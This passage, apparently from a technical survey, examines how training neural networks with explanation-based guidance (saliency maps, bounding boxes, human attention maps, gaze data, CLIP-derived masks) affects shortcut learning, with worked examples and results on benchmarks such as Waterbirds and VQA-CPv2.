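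Accuracy hardly changed, going from 99.4% to 99.3% on handwritten digits, from 92.0% to 91.5% on the small photographs and from 88.9% to 89.8% on film reviews. The training was meant to improve the maps, which became sparser and on some tasks better reflected what the network used. For film reviews, removing the words that the gradient map rated highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.240 on average, compared with 0.200 after ordinary training. Keeping only those words lowered it by 0.013, compared with 0.042. On a fact-checking dataset, both measures stayed almost the same. For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the precision of the maps on synthetic time series fell with five of the six methods of computing them.

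In the two-feature model, this kind of training leaves the model relying on one feature, and the starting weights decide which. Suppose we replace the feature with the smaller weight by a random $+1$ or $-1$, and penalise the squared change in output (in place of KL, since the model predicts a number). If $w_1$ starts slightly larger than $w_2$, the average penalty is $2\lambda w_2^2$. The penalty shrinks $w_2$, the task loss raises $w_1$ to compensate, and training ends at $(1, 0)$, the same result as with perfect marks. If $w_2$ starts slightly larger, training ends at $(0, 1)$, the same result as with entirely wrong marks.

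Saliency-guided training can thus specify that the network should use few features, but not which ones. Ismail and colleagues similarly describe it as regularisation that favours sparse features. In Waterbirds, a network that began by using the background would learn to discard the bird. *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022) extends the method to medical images and presents it as a way to eliminate shortcuts. It too masks the features with low gradients, which can remove a shortcut only if the network already depends on it less than on the intended feature. Where the shortcut is easier to learn, as in most of the cases that call for guidance, I would expect masking to remove the intended feature and leave the shortcut.

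### What the linear model leaves out

In a linear model, the gradient is the same at every input, so a penalty at the training points controls the model everywhere. A network's gradient can vary from one input to the next. Consider the function

$$f(x) = \tfrac12\big(3x_2 - x_2^3\big),$$

which ignores $x_1$ completely. At $x_2 = 1$ it equals 1 and at $x_2 = -1$ it equals $-1$, so it fits every label in the example. Its derivative, $\tfrac32(1 - x_2^2)$, is zero at both points. Task loss and guidance loss are both zero, even with perfect marks, and the model is wrong on every reversed example.

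Heo and colleagues prove a general version of this for a family of smooth random functions of two inputs. Even when the gradient in the shortcut direction is exactly zero at each training point, the function still changes as the shortcut's value moves away from those points, and the change is small only if the functions are very smooth. They saw the same effect in a small network, where the boundary between classes ran parallel to the shortcut's axis near each training point but curved in between. Only strong weight decay straightened it. But weight decay also reduces the network's dependence on the relevant features, as Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) point out in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*.

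Their alternative is to penalise the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each training point:

$$\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert<\epsilon}\ \big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi)\big\rVert .$$

If this maximum is at most $\delta$, moving the marked features by less than $\epsilon$ changes the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. For the cubic function with $\epsilon = 0.5$, the largest gradient is about 1.9, so the penalty detects the shortcut. It would miss a function that stayed flat within 0.5 of both training points and rose steeply between them. Ghitu and colleagues also have to approximate the maximum, because computing it exactly is infeasible for realistic networks.

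The example has a single shortcut feature, but an image can contain many irrelevant pixels that carry the same information. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model with $D$ irrelevant features that all equal $y$ and one relevant feature with noise of variance $1/K$. After training with random changes to the irrelevant features, those features together hold $D/(D+K)$ of the total weight. With $K = 10$, their share is half for ten copies and 99% for a thousand. The share grows because each copy needs only a small weight when there are many, so the sum of the squared weights is small. A squared gradient penalty has the same weakness. With a general $\lambda$, the share becomes $D/(D+\lambda K)$, so $\lambda$ has to grow with the number of copies.

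The linear model also has to use one pair of weights for all examples, so the effects of correct and wrong marks average out. A flexible network can respond differently to different kinds of photographs. If annotators make mistakes mainly on swimming birds, for example, the network could learn to use the water in those photographs and the bird in most others. Its accuracy on swimming birds would then be hard to predict from the overall share of wrong marks.

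Finally, the example assumes that the shortcut is an input feature that someone can mark. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) examines systems that grade spoken English, where the length of an answer can act as a shortcut. A grader that receives the raw sound wave has no separate input for length. Every part of the recording contributes to the length, including the speech the grader is supposed to assess, so no mask can remove the length and leave the speech.

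## Where do guidance signals come from, and what errors do they carry?

In the two-feature model, wrong marks were a fixed share of the total. In practice, both the share and the pattern of mistakes depend on who or what makes the marks. People outline objects, sharpen blurred photographs, underline words or wear eye trackers, and each task has its own typical errors. Another network can mark a whole dataset with little human effort, but all the marks share that network's biases.

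### Outlines and boxes

A segmentation mask traces an object pixel by pixel. A bounding box, the smallest rectangle around the object, takes much less work to draw but includes some background. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) sets aside a group of ImageNet photographs whose boxes cover almost the entire picture. Hardly any pixels lie outside such a box, so a penalty on gradients outside it is close to zero whichever parts of the image the classifier relies on.

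Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tested how precise and how numerous boxes need to be. Let $A_i^+$ be the positive part of the saliency map at pixel $i$, and let $M_i$ be 1 inside the box and 0 outside. The share of the map that falls inside the box is

$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{\sum_i M_i A_i^+}{\sum_i A_i^+}.$$

EPG stands for "energy-based pointing game". Rao and colleagues used $-\mathrm{EPG}$ as the guidance loss and called it the Energy loss. They compared it with an older alternative, the $L_1$ loss, which scales the map to a maximum of 1 and averages the absolute difference between map and box over all pixels.

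Suppose a box covers 100 pixels and the bird fills 60 of them. A map that is evenly bright on the bird and dark everywhere else has an EPG of 1, the best possible value. The $L_1$ loss still counts the 40 background pixels in the box as errors, and the network can reduce these errors only by becoming sensitive to the background there. The $L_1$ loss therefore trains the network to match the box even where the box is imprecise, while the Energy loss lets the network use any part of the box.

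Rao and colleagues tested imprecise boxes by enlarging them by 10%, 25% and 50% during training on a collection of everyday photographs. The maps of networks trained with the Energy loss hardly changed, while those of networks trained with the $L_1$ loss became much worse. Guidance also worked with few boxes. With boxes on 1% of the training images (25 photographs), EPG rose by up to 23 percentage points, and the F1 score (a measure of classification that counts both misses and false alarms) fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them.

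The Energy loss does not penalize a network for using the water inside a duck's box. But when Rao and colleagues compared the maps with precise outlines, networks trained with this loss focused more on the object within the box than networks trained with the $L_1$ loss. One likely reason is that a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so a penalty that weakens its response to water outside the box also weakens its response to water inside. The penalty would not have this effect on something that appears only inside the box, such as a dog's collar.

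These tests of coarse boxes measured which regions the saliency maps highlighted, not accuracy on shifted data. The errors were also milder than drawing a box around the wrong object, because an enlarged box still contains the whole object.

Rao and colleagues tested the effect on accuracy using a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its usual background, with boxes around the birds in a random 1% of the training images, or about 48 photographs. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over four runs, rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 51.1% with the $L_1$ loss. They then relabelled the photographs by background, land or water, and treated everything outside the box as relevant. Worst-group accuracy on this task rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. A few dozen rough boxes can therefore steer a network towards using either the bird or the background, though 56.1% is only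 slightly better than guessing between two classes.

### Maps of human attention

A box marks one object, but answering a question about a photograph may require evidence from several places. For *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), Das, Agrawal and colleagues collected the attention maps that the HINT method later used for training. About 800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rubbed blurred photographs to sharpen the parts that would help answer the question. The resulting dataset, VQA-HAT, covers 58,475 of the 248,349 training questions in a standard collection.

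To test whether the maps contained enough information, the team showed the partly sharpened photographs to other people and asked them the questions. They answered 78.7% correctly, close to the 80.0% for people who saw the original photographs. The test is lenient, though, because some answers are easy to guess from the wording of the question alone.

The score depended on what the annotators could see. It was 78.7% when they could see the correct answer and 75.2% when they could not. It dropped to 71.2% when they had both the answer and the original photograph next to the blurred one, perhaps because they no longer had to sharpen anything to understand the scene. The best-scoring maps therefore record the regions people chose to support an answer they already knew, which may differ from the regions they would have used to find it.

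Paying annotators per task adds another bias, because it rewards speed and so encourages them to sharpen as little as possible. Das and colleagues consider this useful because it discourages annotators from sharpening everything. But if a photograph shows two zebras and an annotator sharpens only one, a penalty on everything outside the map treats the other zebra as irrelevant.

More careful annotators would not fully solve this problem, because no single set of pixels is the proper evidence. If the answer to a question is "a cat", any region that contains the cat is sufficient. Das and colleagues point out that even the smallest sufficient region is ill-defined for pixels, because blacking out random pixels of the cat would usually leave the question answerable.

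People also disagree. For each question in a validation set, the team collected three maps, divided each into a 14-by-14 grid and compared how the maps ranked the cells. The average rank correlation between two people was 0.623, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Some of that agreement has little to do with the question. An artificial map that was simply bright in the middle had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps. Treating these averages as ordinary correlations gives a rough estimate of the agreement that remains once the centre is accounted for:

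$$\frac{0.623 - 0.458^2}{1 - 0.458^2} \approx 0.52.$$

The emphasis on the centre in these maps is partly justified, because photographers put their subject there and people ask about the subject. But a network trained on the maps might learn to favour the centre even when the evidence is at the edge, and collecting more maps in the same way would not correct that.

### Gaze, marked words and marked moments

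An eye tracker records where people look while they perform the task, so they don't have to mark anything separately. But it needs special equipment, and Das and colleagues describe gaze as difficult and expensive to collect on a large scale. Some researchers therefore record mouse movements over a blurred picture instead.

Gaze is useful for *imitation learning*, in which a network learns to copy a person's actions. A driving network might learn to associate braking with the dashboard brake light, even though braking turns the light on. The driver would be looking at the car in front, so a guidance loss could shift the network's sensitivity to that car. Saran and colleagues (2021) used such a loss to compare a network's attention with the demonstrator's gaze, and Karalus reports in *Tell me why* (2024) that it made imitation learning more efficient.

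Gaze does not always show what information a person used. A driver may glance at an irrelevant billboard or notice a cyclist from the corner of an eye. Drivers may also react some time after seeing something, so the gaze recorded when they brake can already be on something else. Gaze data can also have a much stronger centre bias than VQA-HAT. Das and colleagues found a correlation of 0.877 between their central map and the output of a model trained to predict where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds.

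Marking words in a text takes little effort, but annotators are likely to stop once they have marked enough to justify the label. If a film review contains five complaints and the annotator underlines two, a penalty on unmarked words discourages the network from using the other three. Ghaeini and colleagues avoid this by not penalising unmarked words, but this gives a weaker signal.

Karalus applies the same idea to moments in time. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and chooses the better one, and a *reward model* learns to predict these choices. Karalus also lets the person mark the time steps that decided the choice. The method computes the reward model's gradient with respect to the recorded state and action at each step, sums the absolute values within the step, and penalises disagreement with the marks. People mark whole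 steps because they may not understand individual sensor readings, and there would be too many to mark.

Karalus found that the marks can speed up learning on three simulated walking and hopping robots, with 700 comparisons each. However, a simulated annotator provided both the choices and the marks. A real person might mark the moment the robot falls and overlook the misplaced foot half a second earlier. The experiment does not show how much such errors would matter.

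### Slopes from an earlier network

The idea of using one network to guide another is older than saliency maps for images. In the early 1990s, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell developed *explanation-based neural network learning* for programs, such as robot controllers, that learn a series of related tasks. Networks trained on earlier tasks serve as a rough theory of the new task. For each new training example, these networks predict the target value, and the program computes the gradient of that prediction with respect to the input. The new network learns to match both the observed value and this gradient.

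Write $A$ for the prediction of the earlier networks, $f$ for the new network and $y_n$ for the observed value. The loss is

$$L = \sum_n \Big[ \big(y_n - f(x_n)\big)^2 + \mu_n \sum_d \Big( \frac{\partial A}{\partial x_d} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d} \Big)^2 \Big], \qquad \mu_n = 1 - \frac{|A(x_n) - y_n|}{c},$$

with all derivatives taken at $x_n$, and with $c$ large enough to keep $\mu_n$ between 0 and 1. The number $\mu_n$ is a guidance weight that varies from example to example. If the earlier networks predict an example perfectly, their slopes count in full. If they are badly wrong, the new network ignores the slopes and learns from the observed value alone.

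This loss sets a target slope for every feature, whereas the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues only pushes irrelevant slopes towards zero. Target slopes also let a model learn from fewer examples, because each one constrains the function in a small region around an example as well as at the example.

The weight $\mu_n$ does not protect against shortcuts, though. Suppose the earlier network in the two-feature example uses only the shortcut, so $A(x) = x_2$. It predicts every example correctly, so $\mu_n = 1$ for all of them. Its slopes are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so the guidance, applied at full strength, favours a student with those same weights, which has a total loss of zero.

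If 5% of the examples break the correlation, setting $c = 2$ reduces $\mu_n$ to zero for those examples, but the other 95% still train the model towards the wrong slopes. Correct values are evidence for correct slopes only when the training data can distinguish between the candidate explanations, which is not the case in an underspecified problem.

### Turning task words into maps

Developers can usually say that a task is about birds, even when they can't outline the birds in thousands of images. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) introduces GALS, a method that converts such a description into an attention map for every training image.

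The conversion relies on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Its text network and image network each output a list of numbers. Training brings the two lists close together for matching captions and images and pushes them apart for mismatched ones, so their similarity $s$ measures how well any phrase fits any image.

GALS computes $s$ for each photograph with the phrases "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird". It then applies Grad-CAM to the last convolutional block of the image network. The output of this block consists of many channels, each a grid of 7 by 7 values. Let $C^k$ be the grid of channel $k$. Grad-CAM gives the channel a weight equal to the average effect of its values on the similarity, and adds up the weighted grids:

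$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial C^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map}_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k C^k_{ij}\Big).$$

A cell is bright if its features make the image a better match for the phrase. GALS averages the maps for the two phrases, scales the result to between 0 and 1, and enlarges it to the photograph's 224 by 224 pixels. Each original cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the map cannot closely follow a bird's outline.

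The final step is to train an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The guidance loss for one image is $\sum_i |g_i|(1 - G_i)$, where $G_i$ is the value of the finished map at pixel $i$ and $g_i$ is the classifier's input gradient there. A pixel with a map value of 0.7 thus receives 30% of the full penalty. CLIP is not used after training.

Petryk and colleagues tested GALS on the original Waterbirds, where 95% of the training images follow the correlation, and on a version where all of them do. The table gives mean accuracy over the four groups and worst-group accuracy, in per cent. The results for the unguided classifier and GALS are averages over ten runs.

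| Method | 95%: mean | 95%: worst group | 100%: mean | 100%: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone, from the class names | 73.2 | 43.5 | 73.2 | 43.5 |
| Simple classifier on CLIP's image features | 80.6 | 56.9 | 68.4 | 32.2 |
| ResNet-50, unguided | 86.9 | 73.1 | 69.8 | 34.3 |
| ResNet-50 with GALS | 89.1 | 76.5 | 79.7 | 56.7 |

The guidance helped most where the labels contained the least information. Worst-group accuracy rose by 22.4 points without the exceptions, compared with 3.5 points when they were present, where the standard deviation between runs was more than two points. CLIP reached only 43.5% on the worst group, less than the student it guided. The student can outperform CLIP because GALS only uses CLIP to locate the bird, which does not require distinguishing between kinds of bird.

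Changing the prompt can train a model to recognise the background instead, using the same photographs, and is much easier than redrawing thousands of masks. Petryk and colleagues kept the training set without the exceptions and changed the phrases to descriptions such as "a photo of a landscape". Worst-group accuracy on background recognition rose from 72.9% to 80.2%.

GALS also worked on less artificial data, a set of photographs of five kinds of red meat. Sauce appears more often with ribs than with steak in these photographs, and some of the training labels are wrong. Using maps for the prompt "a photo of meat" raised accuracy from 67.4% to 71.2%.

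The way $\lambda$ was chosen makes the Waterbirds results a little less impressive. Petryk and colleagues tried 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, chose 10,000 by validation accuracy, and kept it for the harder version. Each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water in their validation images, which therefore serve as a small test set with a shifted distribution, something developers facing an unknown shortcut would not have. Rao and colleagues kept the correlation between bird and background perfect in their validation images, as in training.

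Petryk and colleagues also tested variants of GALS, using two versions of CLIP as the source of maps and three ways of measuring the classifier's own attention. On validation images from the original Waterbirds, accuracy on waterbirds ranged from 79.0% to 85.3%. The final version of GALS had the highest accuracy on waterbirds, although the other version of CLIP gave a slightly better average over both classes. Penalising attention where CLIP's map had low values worked slightly better than making the classifier's attention match the map. None of the variants replaced CLIP's maps with random ones, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the maps' information about where the bird was.

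When CLIP highlights the wrong part of an image, the student model tends to focus there too. Petryk and colleagues show examples of this in both the bird and the food photographs. They also note that CLIP may perform poorly on descriptions that combine several objects, such as a person in a blue shirt next to a table. Occasionally, a phrase produced a map of all zeros, which would have marked every pixel as irrelevant, so GALS used the other phrase instead.

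*Guiding Visual Question Answering with Attention Priors* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2022) replaces human attention maps with maps learned from pairs of questions and photographs. The method splits each question into noun phrases and trains a network to match the words more closely with regions of the paired photograph than with regions of other photographs. This step doesn't use the answers. The resulting maps guide the answering network's attention weights during training and continue to adjust them in use.

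Taking hints from the words of a question avoids inconsistent annotators, but those words do not always name the evidence. For "What is the man eating?", the hint highlights the man, but the answer depends on the banana he is eating. The network has to learn from the labels alone to look beyond the highlighted region.

### Masks learned together with the classifier

General-purpose segmentation models are another source of masks that need no manual labelling. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) divides almost any photograph into regions, but it has no information about the task. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which SAM's mask covers the surroundings instead of the dogs in the photograph, breaks into fragments or is almost empty.

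Hong and colleagues tested SAM's masks as guidance on VLCS, a benchmark of four photo collections with five classes. The masks lowered accuracy on all four collections compared with training without guidance, with the largest drop from 80.3% to 77.7%. Using each pixel's brightness as the mask gave higher accuracy than SAM on all four. On photographs of wild animals from four camera locations, SAM's masks raised accuracy at two locations and lowered it at the others. Hong and colleagues conclude that both kinds of mask improve on training without guidance, but accuracy rose in only two of eight cases with SAM's masks and four of eight with brightness.

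Their own method, ALIGN, trains a small network, the *masker*, alongside the classifier. Let $M(x)$ be the mask for an image, with values between 0 and 1, and let $f_y$ be the classifier's probability for the correct label. The masker tries to bring the difference

$$\Delta(x) = f_y\big(x \odot M(x)\big) - f_y\big(x \odot (1 - M(x))\big)$$

close to 1 by minimising $(\Delta - 1)^2$. This means finding a region that is enough for a confident correct answer, while the rest of the image is not. Further penalties keep the mask small and smooth. The masker and classifier take turns: the masker updates while the classifier stays fixed, and then the classifier learns to fit the labels and to align its Grad-CAM map with the new mask.

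ALIGN had higher accuracy than the same training without guidance on six of the eight collections. Hong and colleagues also trained classifiers on each of the four VLCS collections and tested them on the other three, giving twelve shifts. ALIGN did better than ordinary training on eight of these, by up to 6.6 points, and worse on four, by up to 7.6 points. Hong and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

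The masker learns which parts of the image are relevant only from the classifier. Suppose the classifier relies on the background and gives the correct label a probability of 1 when the right background is visible and 0.5 when it is not. A mask that keeps only the water has $\Delta = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and a loss of 0.25. A mask that keeps only the bird has $\Delta = 0.5 - 1 = -0.5$ and a loss of 2.25. The masker therefore selects the water, and the next step trains the classifier to rely on it more. ALIGN also starts by training without masks, which gives the classifier time to learn an easy shortcut. On data like Waterbirds, ALIGN could strengthen the shortcut in the same way as saliency-guided training.

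Hong and colleagues prove that leaving relevant features out of a mask never reduces the lowest attainable error, and increases it if a missing feature adds information. Masks can therefore fail by including the shortcut or by excluding good evidence. A penalty on mask size reduces the risk of including the shortcut but increases the risk of excluding good evidence.

*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) builds the masks into the classifier. At several depths, a small network produces a grid of zeros and ones. Multiplying the features by this grid removes the positions marked zero from later calculations. Training uses the class labels and, for Waterbirds, a penalty that gradually reduces the share of ones to a target of 25% or 35%. The next table compares worst-group accuracy (%) on Waterbirds without the exceptions. For AIM, it shows the best setting for each network.

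| Source of guidance | Classifier | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes on 1% of images (Rao and colleagues) | B-cos ResNet-50 | 43.4 | 56.1 |
| CLIP maps on all images (Petryk and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 34.3 | 56.7 |
| Masks learned from labels (Alshami and colleagues) | ConvNeXt-tiny | 39.6 | 78.1 |
| Masks learned from labels (Alshami and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 41.3 | 52.2 |
| Masks learned from labels (Alshami and colleagues) | ResNet-101 | 36.5 | 38.8 |

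One classifier guided by about 48 human-drawn boxes reached the same level as another guided by CLIP maps on all 4,795 images. The comparison isn't fair, because the classifiers and training procedures differ (one is a B-cos network, which is built so that each pixel's contribution can be read off exactly). But it suggests that a little careful human work can compete with a lot of automatic guidance.

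AIM's 78.1% is the best result in the table and the hardest to interpret. The labels cannot have identified the bird, so the information probably came from the preference for small regions combined with what ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer design than the ResNets, had learned from ImageNet. That would explain why AIM did so little for ResNet-101. For ResNet-50, another setting of AIM scored 40.1%, slightly below the network without masks.

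Better localisation does not fully explain the gain either. In one setting, ConvNeXt-tiny with AIM reached 77.1% on the worst group, but its EPG was 57.2%, the same as without AIM. A preference for small regions would also be unhelpful when the shortcut is small, like an ink mark beside a skin lesion.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose a teacher supplies a target slope for the water in each of $N$ photographs. The correct target is zero, but the teacher gives $t_n = b + \varepsilon_n$, where $b$ is a bias common to all photographs and $\varepsilon_n$ is an error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A student with a single slope $w$ that minimises $\sum_n (w - t_n)^2$ will settle on the average of the targets. If the errors in any two photographs have correlation $\rho$, the student's expected squared error is

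$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = b^2 + \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\Big).$$

When the errors are independent and there is no bias, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2/N$. With $\sigma = 1$, the typical error is 0.1 for 100 photographs and 0.01 for 10,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the typical error is 0.33 for 100 photographs and still 0.32 for 10,000. Adding more of these photographs can never reduce the error below that of ten photographs with independent errors. The bias $b$ does not shrink as photographs are added, so with enough data the student reproduces it almost exactly.

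When marks can only be right or wrong, their errors cannot cancel by being too high in one image and too low in another. As in the two-feature model, independent mistakes weaken the guidance but don't change its direction as long as fewer than half of the marks are wrong.

A flexible network can learn errors in the guidance signal if it can predict them from the image. It can't predict when an annotator's hand slipped, so across many similar photographs the best it can do is follow the average mark. But if CLIP's mistakes are concentrated on swimming birds, the network can predict them, and more maps from CLIP would only teach it to repeat them more reliably.

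Averaging guidance signals reduces only the errors that differ between them. Combining two phrases in GALS reduces the influence of the wording, but both maps come from the same CLIP model and can share its errors. Using three annotators can correct individual slips, but not a shared preference for the centre or the effect of a payment scheme that rewards all of them for sharpening too little of the image. Hints written by a single language model may also share errors. Combining human boxes with CLIP maps is more promising, because people and CLIP probably make different mistakes.

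### Shortcuts inside the object

Even a perfect outline of a bird only specifies where the evidence is. Suppose that all the waterbirds in a training set are grey and all the landbirds are brown, and that one classifier uses the bird's shape while another uses its colour. Both depend only on pixels inside the outline, so a penalty on gradients outside it is zero for both. Their task losses are also equal, so the total loss is the same for every value of $\lambda$. The Energy loss doesn't distinguish between them either. It works with coarse boxes because it lets the network use anything inside them, including colour.

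Inside the mask, the $L_1$ loss constrains only how the map's sensitivity spreads over positions. Grey feathers cover the whole bird, so a classifier that depends on colour could satisfy this constraint at least as easily as one that depends on the shape of the feet.

Petryk and colleagues state that GALS cannot separate features that appear in the same part of an image. They give the example of estimating a person's age when age and race are correlated in the training data. Both are visible in the same face, so a mask cannot isolate age. A mask also cannot separate the length of a recording from the speech in it.

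Another of their experiments has both kinds of shortcut. The task was to label the apparent gender of people in photographs, and the training set contained more than twice as many men as women. Some surroundings and objects also appeared more often with one gender. With maps for "a photo of a person", the classifier's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 74.2% for women but fell from 83.6% to 79.8% for men. Moving attention from the surroundings to the person evidently reduced one source of error. But clothing and hairstyle are part of the person, so if either is a shortcut, these maps direct the classifier towards it.

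## Does the content of the guidance matter?

Boxes and CLIP maps both raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but a gain like this doesn't prove that the network used the information in them. A guidance loss can also shrink the network's gradients, slow its fit to the labels or simply prolong training, whatever the marks show. *Control guidance* separates these effects. Researchers repeat the training with the same loss but replace the real guidance with random or deliberately wrong guidance. If $A$ is accuracy on the shifted test, then

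$$A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{control}}) + (A_{\text{control}} - A_{\text{none}}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the guidance's content, and the second is the effect of everything else about the loss. Most studies of guidance report only the left-hand side.

### Random maps that worked as well as human ones

Shrestha and colleagues measured both brackets for HINT and SCR, the two methods that train a visual question answering network to depend more on relevant regions. They used VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which answer frequencies differ between training and test. For example, the more common answer to yes/no questions is "no" in training and "yes" in the test. A network that answers from the wording of the question therefore does badly.

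HINT and SCR both started from UpDn, a standard network for visual question answering, and trained it further on the questions that had guidance. HINT used the 9% of questions with human attention maps, and SCR used questions with written human explanations, which indicate the relevant objects.

The team then replaced the human scores in three ways. In the reversed version, a region with score $S$ received $1-S$, so the regions people found most relevant got the lowest scores. In the fixed random version, each region received a random score between 0 and 1 and kept it throughout. In the fresh random version, the random scores changed every epoch. Another method used no maps and added a penalty that trains the network to give every answer a score of zero, including the correct one. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. VQAv2 is a related dataset in which the answer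 frequencies do not shift.

| Guidance | VQA-CPv2, training | VQA-CPv2, test | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, reversed | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| HINT, fresh random | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, reversed | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, fixed random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
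| SCR, fresh random | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
| Zero-score penalty on 1% of the data | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

HINT gained 8.1 points on the shifted test, and it still gained 8.0 points with random maps. SCR gained 9.0 points and kept the full gain with random maps.

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether the small differences could be due to chance. They drew 5,000 groups of test questions, averaged each group's accuracy over the five runs and applied Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances. Between versions of the same method, the p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if the true means were equal) ranged from 0.3 to 1.0. Against the unguided network, they all rounded to 0.0. A high p-value doesn't prove that two means are equal, but the largest gap between versions was 0.2 points, so the content of the maps can have had very little effect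 on this score.

Shrestha and colleagues also compared the networks question by question, counting how often two networks were both right or both wrong. HINT with human maps agreed with its three control versions on 90% to 92% of questions, and with the unguided network on 84%. They concluded that human and random maps do not work in fundamentally different ways. However, the three control versions agreed with one another on 94% to 97% of questions, so the human maps may have changed some answers, with gains and losses that cancelled out. Agreement between two runs with the same maps would settle this, but they don't report it.

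### Forgetting the common answers

Shrestha and colleagues explain the gains as *regularisation*, meaning changes to training that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. Every version lowered training accuracy, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 78.0%. They argue that the network forgets which answers were common in training. Forgetting helps on VQA-CPv2, where those frequencies are misleading, but lowers accuracy by two to five points on VQAv2, where they remain useful.

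The scores by question type support this. HINT with human maps raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but only from 12.0% to 13.8% on number questions and from 47.2% to 47.5% on all others. Counting objects is hardly possible without looking at the photograph, so better use of the photograph should have helped on number questions. A weaker habit of answering "no" would mainly help with yes/no questions.

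The zero-score penalty is an even clearer case because it contains no information about images. Let $t$ be the target score of an answer and $p$ the network's score for it. The loss for that answer is

$$-\,t\log p - (1-t)\log(1-p) - \lambda\log(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives $p = t/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the best score for every answer is half its original target, so the order of the answers doesn't change. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would choose the same answers as one trained without the penalty. The gain must come from the way training approaches that minimum, or from the network's inability to reach it. Shrestha and colleagues report the accuracy after eight epochs, and stopping at a different point might change the result.

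They also measured how many correct answers were badly *grounded*, meaning that the answers did not depend mainly on relevant parts of the photograph. A correct answer counted as badly grounded if the region with the largest effect on it was not among the three that people considered most relevant. This was true of 70% of correct answers with HINT and 80% with SCR. The figures were higher for the control versions, so human guidance improved grounding slightly, but most correct answers were still badly grounded.

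### What equal accuracy leaves open

These experiments show that the gains did not require the information in the human maps. That information could still be useful, since real and random maps might give the same score for several other reasons.

The networks hardly followed the guidance. The rank correlation between a network's sensitivities and the human scores was 0.01 without guidance, 0.10 after HINT with human maps and about 0.06 after HINT with fresh random maps. For SCR, the correlation was higher with reversed guidance (0.06) than with real guidance (0.03). These results are strong evidence against the claim that HINT and SCR worked as intended, but only weak evidence about what a network would do if it followed a good map.

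The overall score is also a poor way to look for an effect of content, because averaging over question types may hide one. On open questions, which ask for neither yes/no nor a number, SCR scored 48.0% with human guidance, 46.4% with reversed guidance and 45.1% with random guidance. On yes/no questions, the corresponding scores were 70.3%, 73.4% and 74.7%. Human guidance was 2.9 points better than random guidance on the open questions and 4.4 points worse on the yes/no questions, and these differences cancelled out in the overall score. Shrestha and colleagues did not test the differences for significance, and HINT showed a gap of only 0.6 points on the open questions.

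A third possibility is that the shifted test doesn't require the photograph. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, classified each answer by whether it was correct and whether it depended on the relevant regions. On VQA-CPv2, UpDn answered 36.2% of all questions correctly with bad grounding and 14.2% correctly with good grounding, so about 72% of its correct answers were badly grounded, close to the figure for HINT. If a network can answer most of a test correctly without using the relevant regions, teaching it to use them may not change its score.

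Reich and Schultz built a test in which grounding matters more. For questions that ask for an object's name, they replaced the object in the network's input with others of the same category, so the correct answer might change from "cat" to "dog". UpDn answered 16.3% of these questions correctly, including only 3.7% with bad grounding. After training on inputs that consistently contained accurate information about the relevant objects, its accuracy rose to 64.4%. On the original questions, it rose only from 40.1% to 41.7%. This method corrects the input data instead of adding a guidance loss, but the results show that a conventional test may reveal little about a large change in grounding.

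The problem could be the human maps. In *Attention in Reasoning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out that the regions people sharpened in blurred photographs may not be where they would look when answering a question. A single map also doesn't show the order of the reasoning steps. To find the bag next to a girl in jeans, for example, a person looks for the jeans, then the girl, then the bag. Chen and colleagues instead recorded people's eye movements and whether each person answered correctly.

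Poor maps cannot fully explain the result, because accuracy was just as high with reversed maps. If the maps had contained even some useful information and the networks had followed them, reversing the maps should have lowered accuracy, as it does in the two-feature model. A better explanation is that the networks followed the maps only weakly, or that the test doesn't require grounding.

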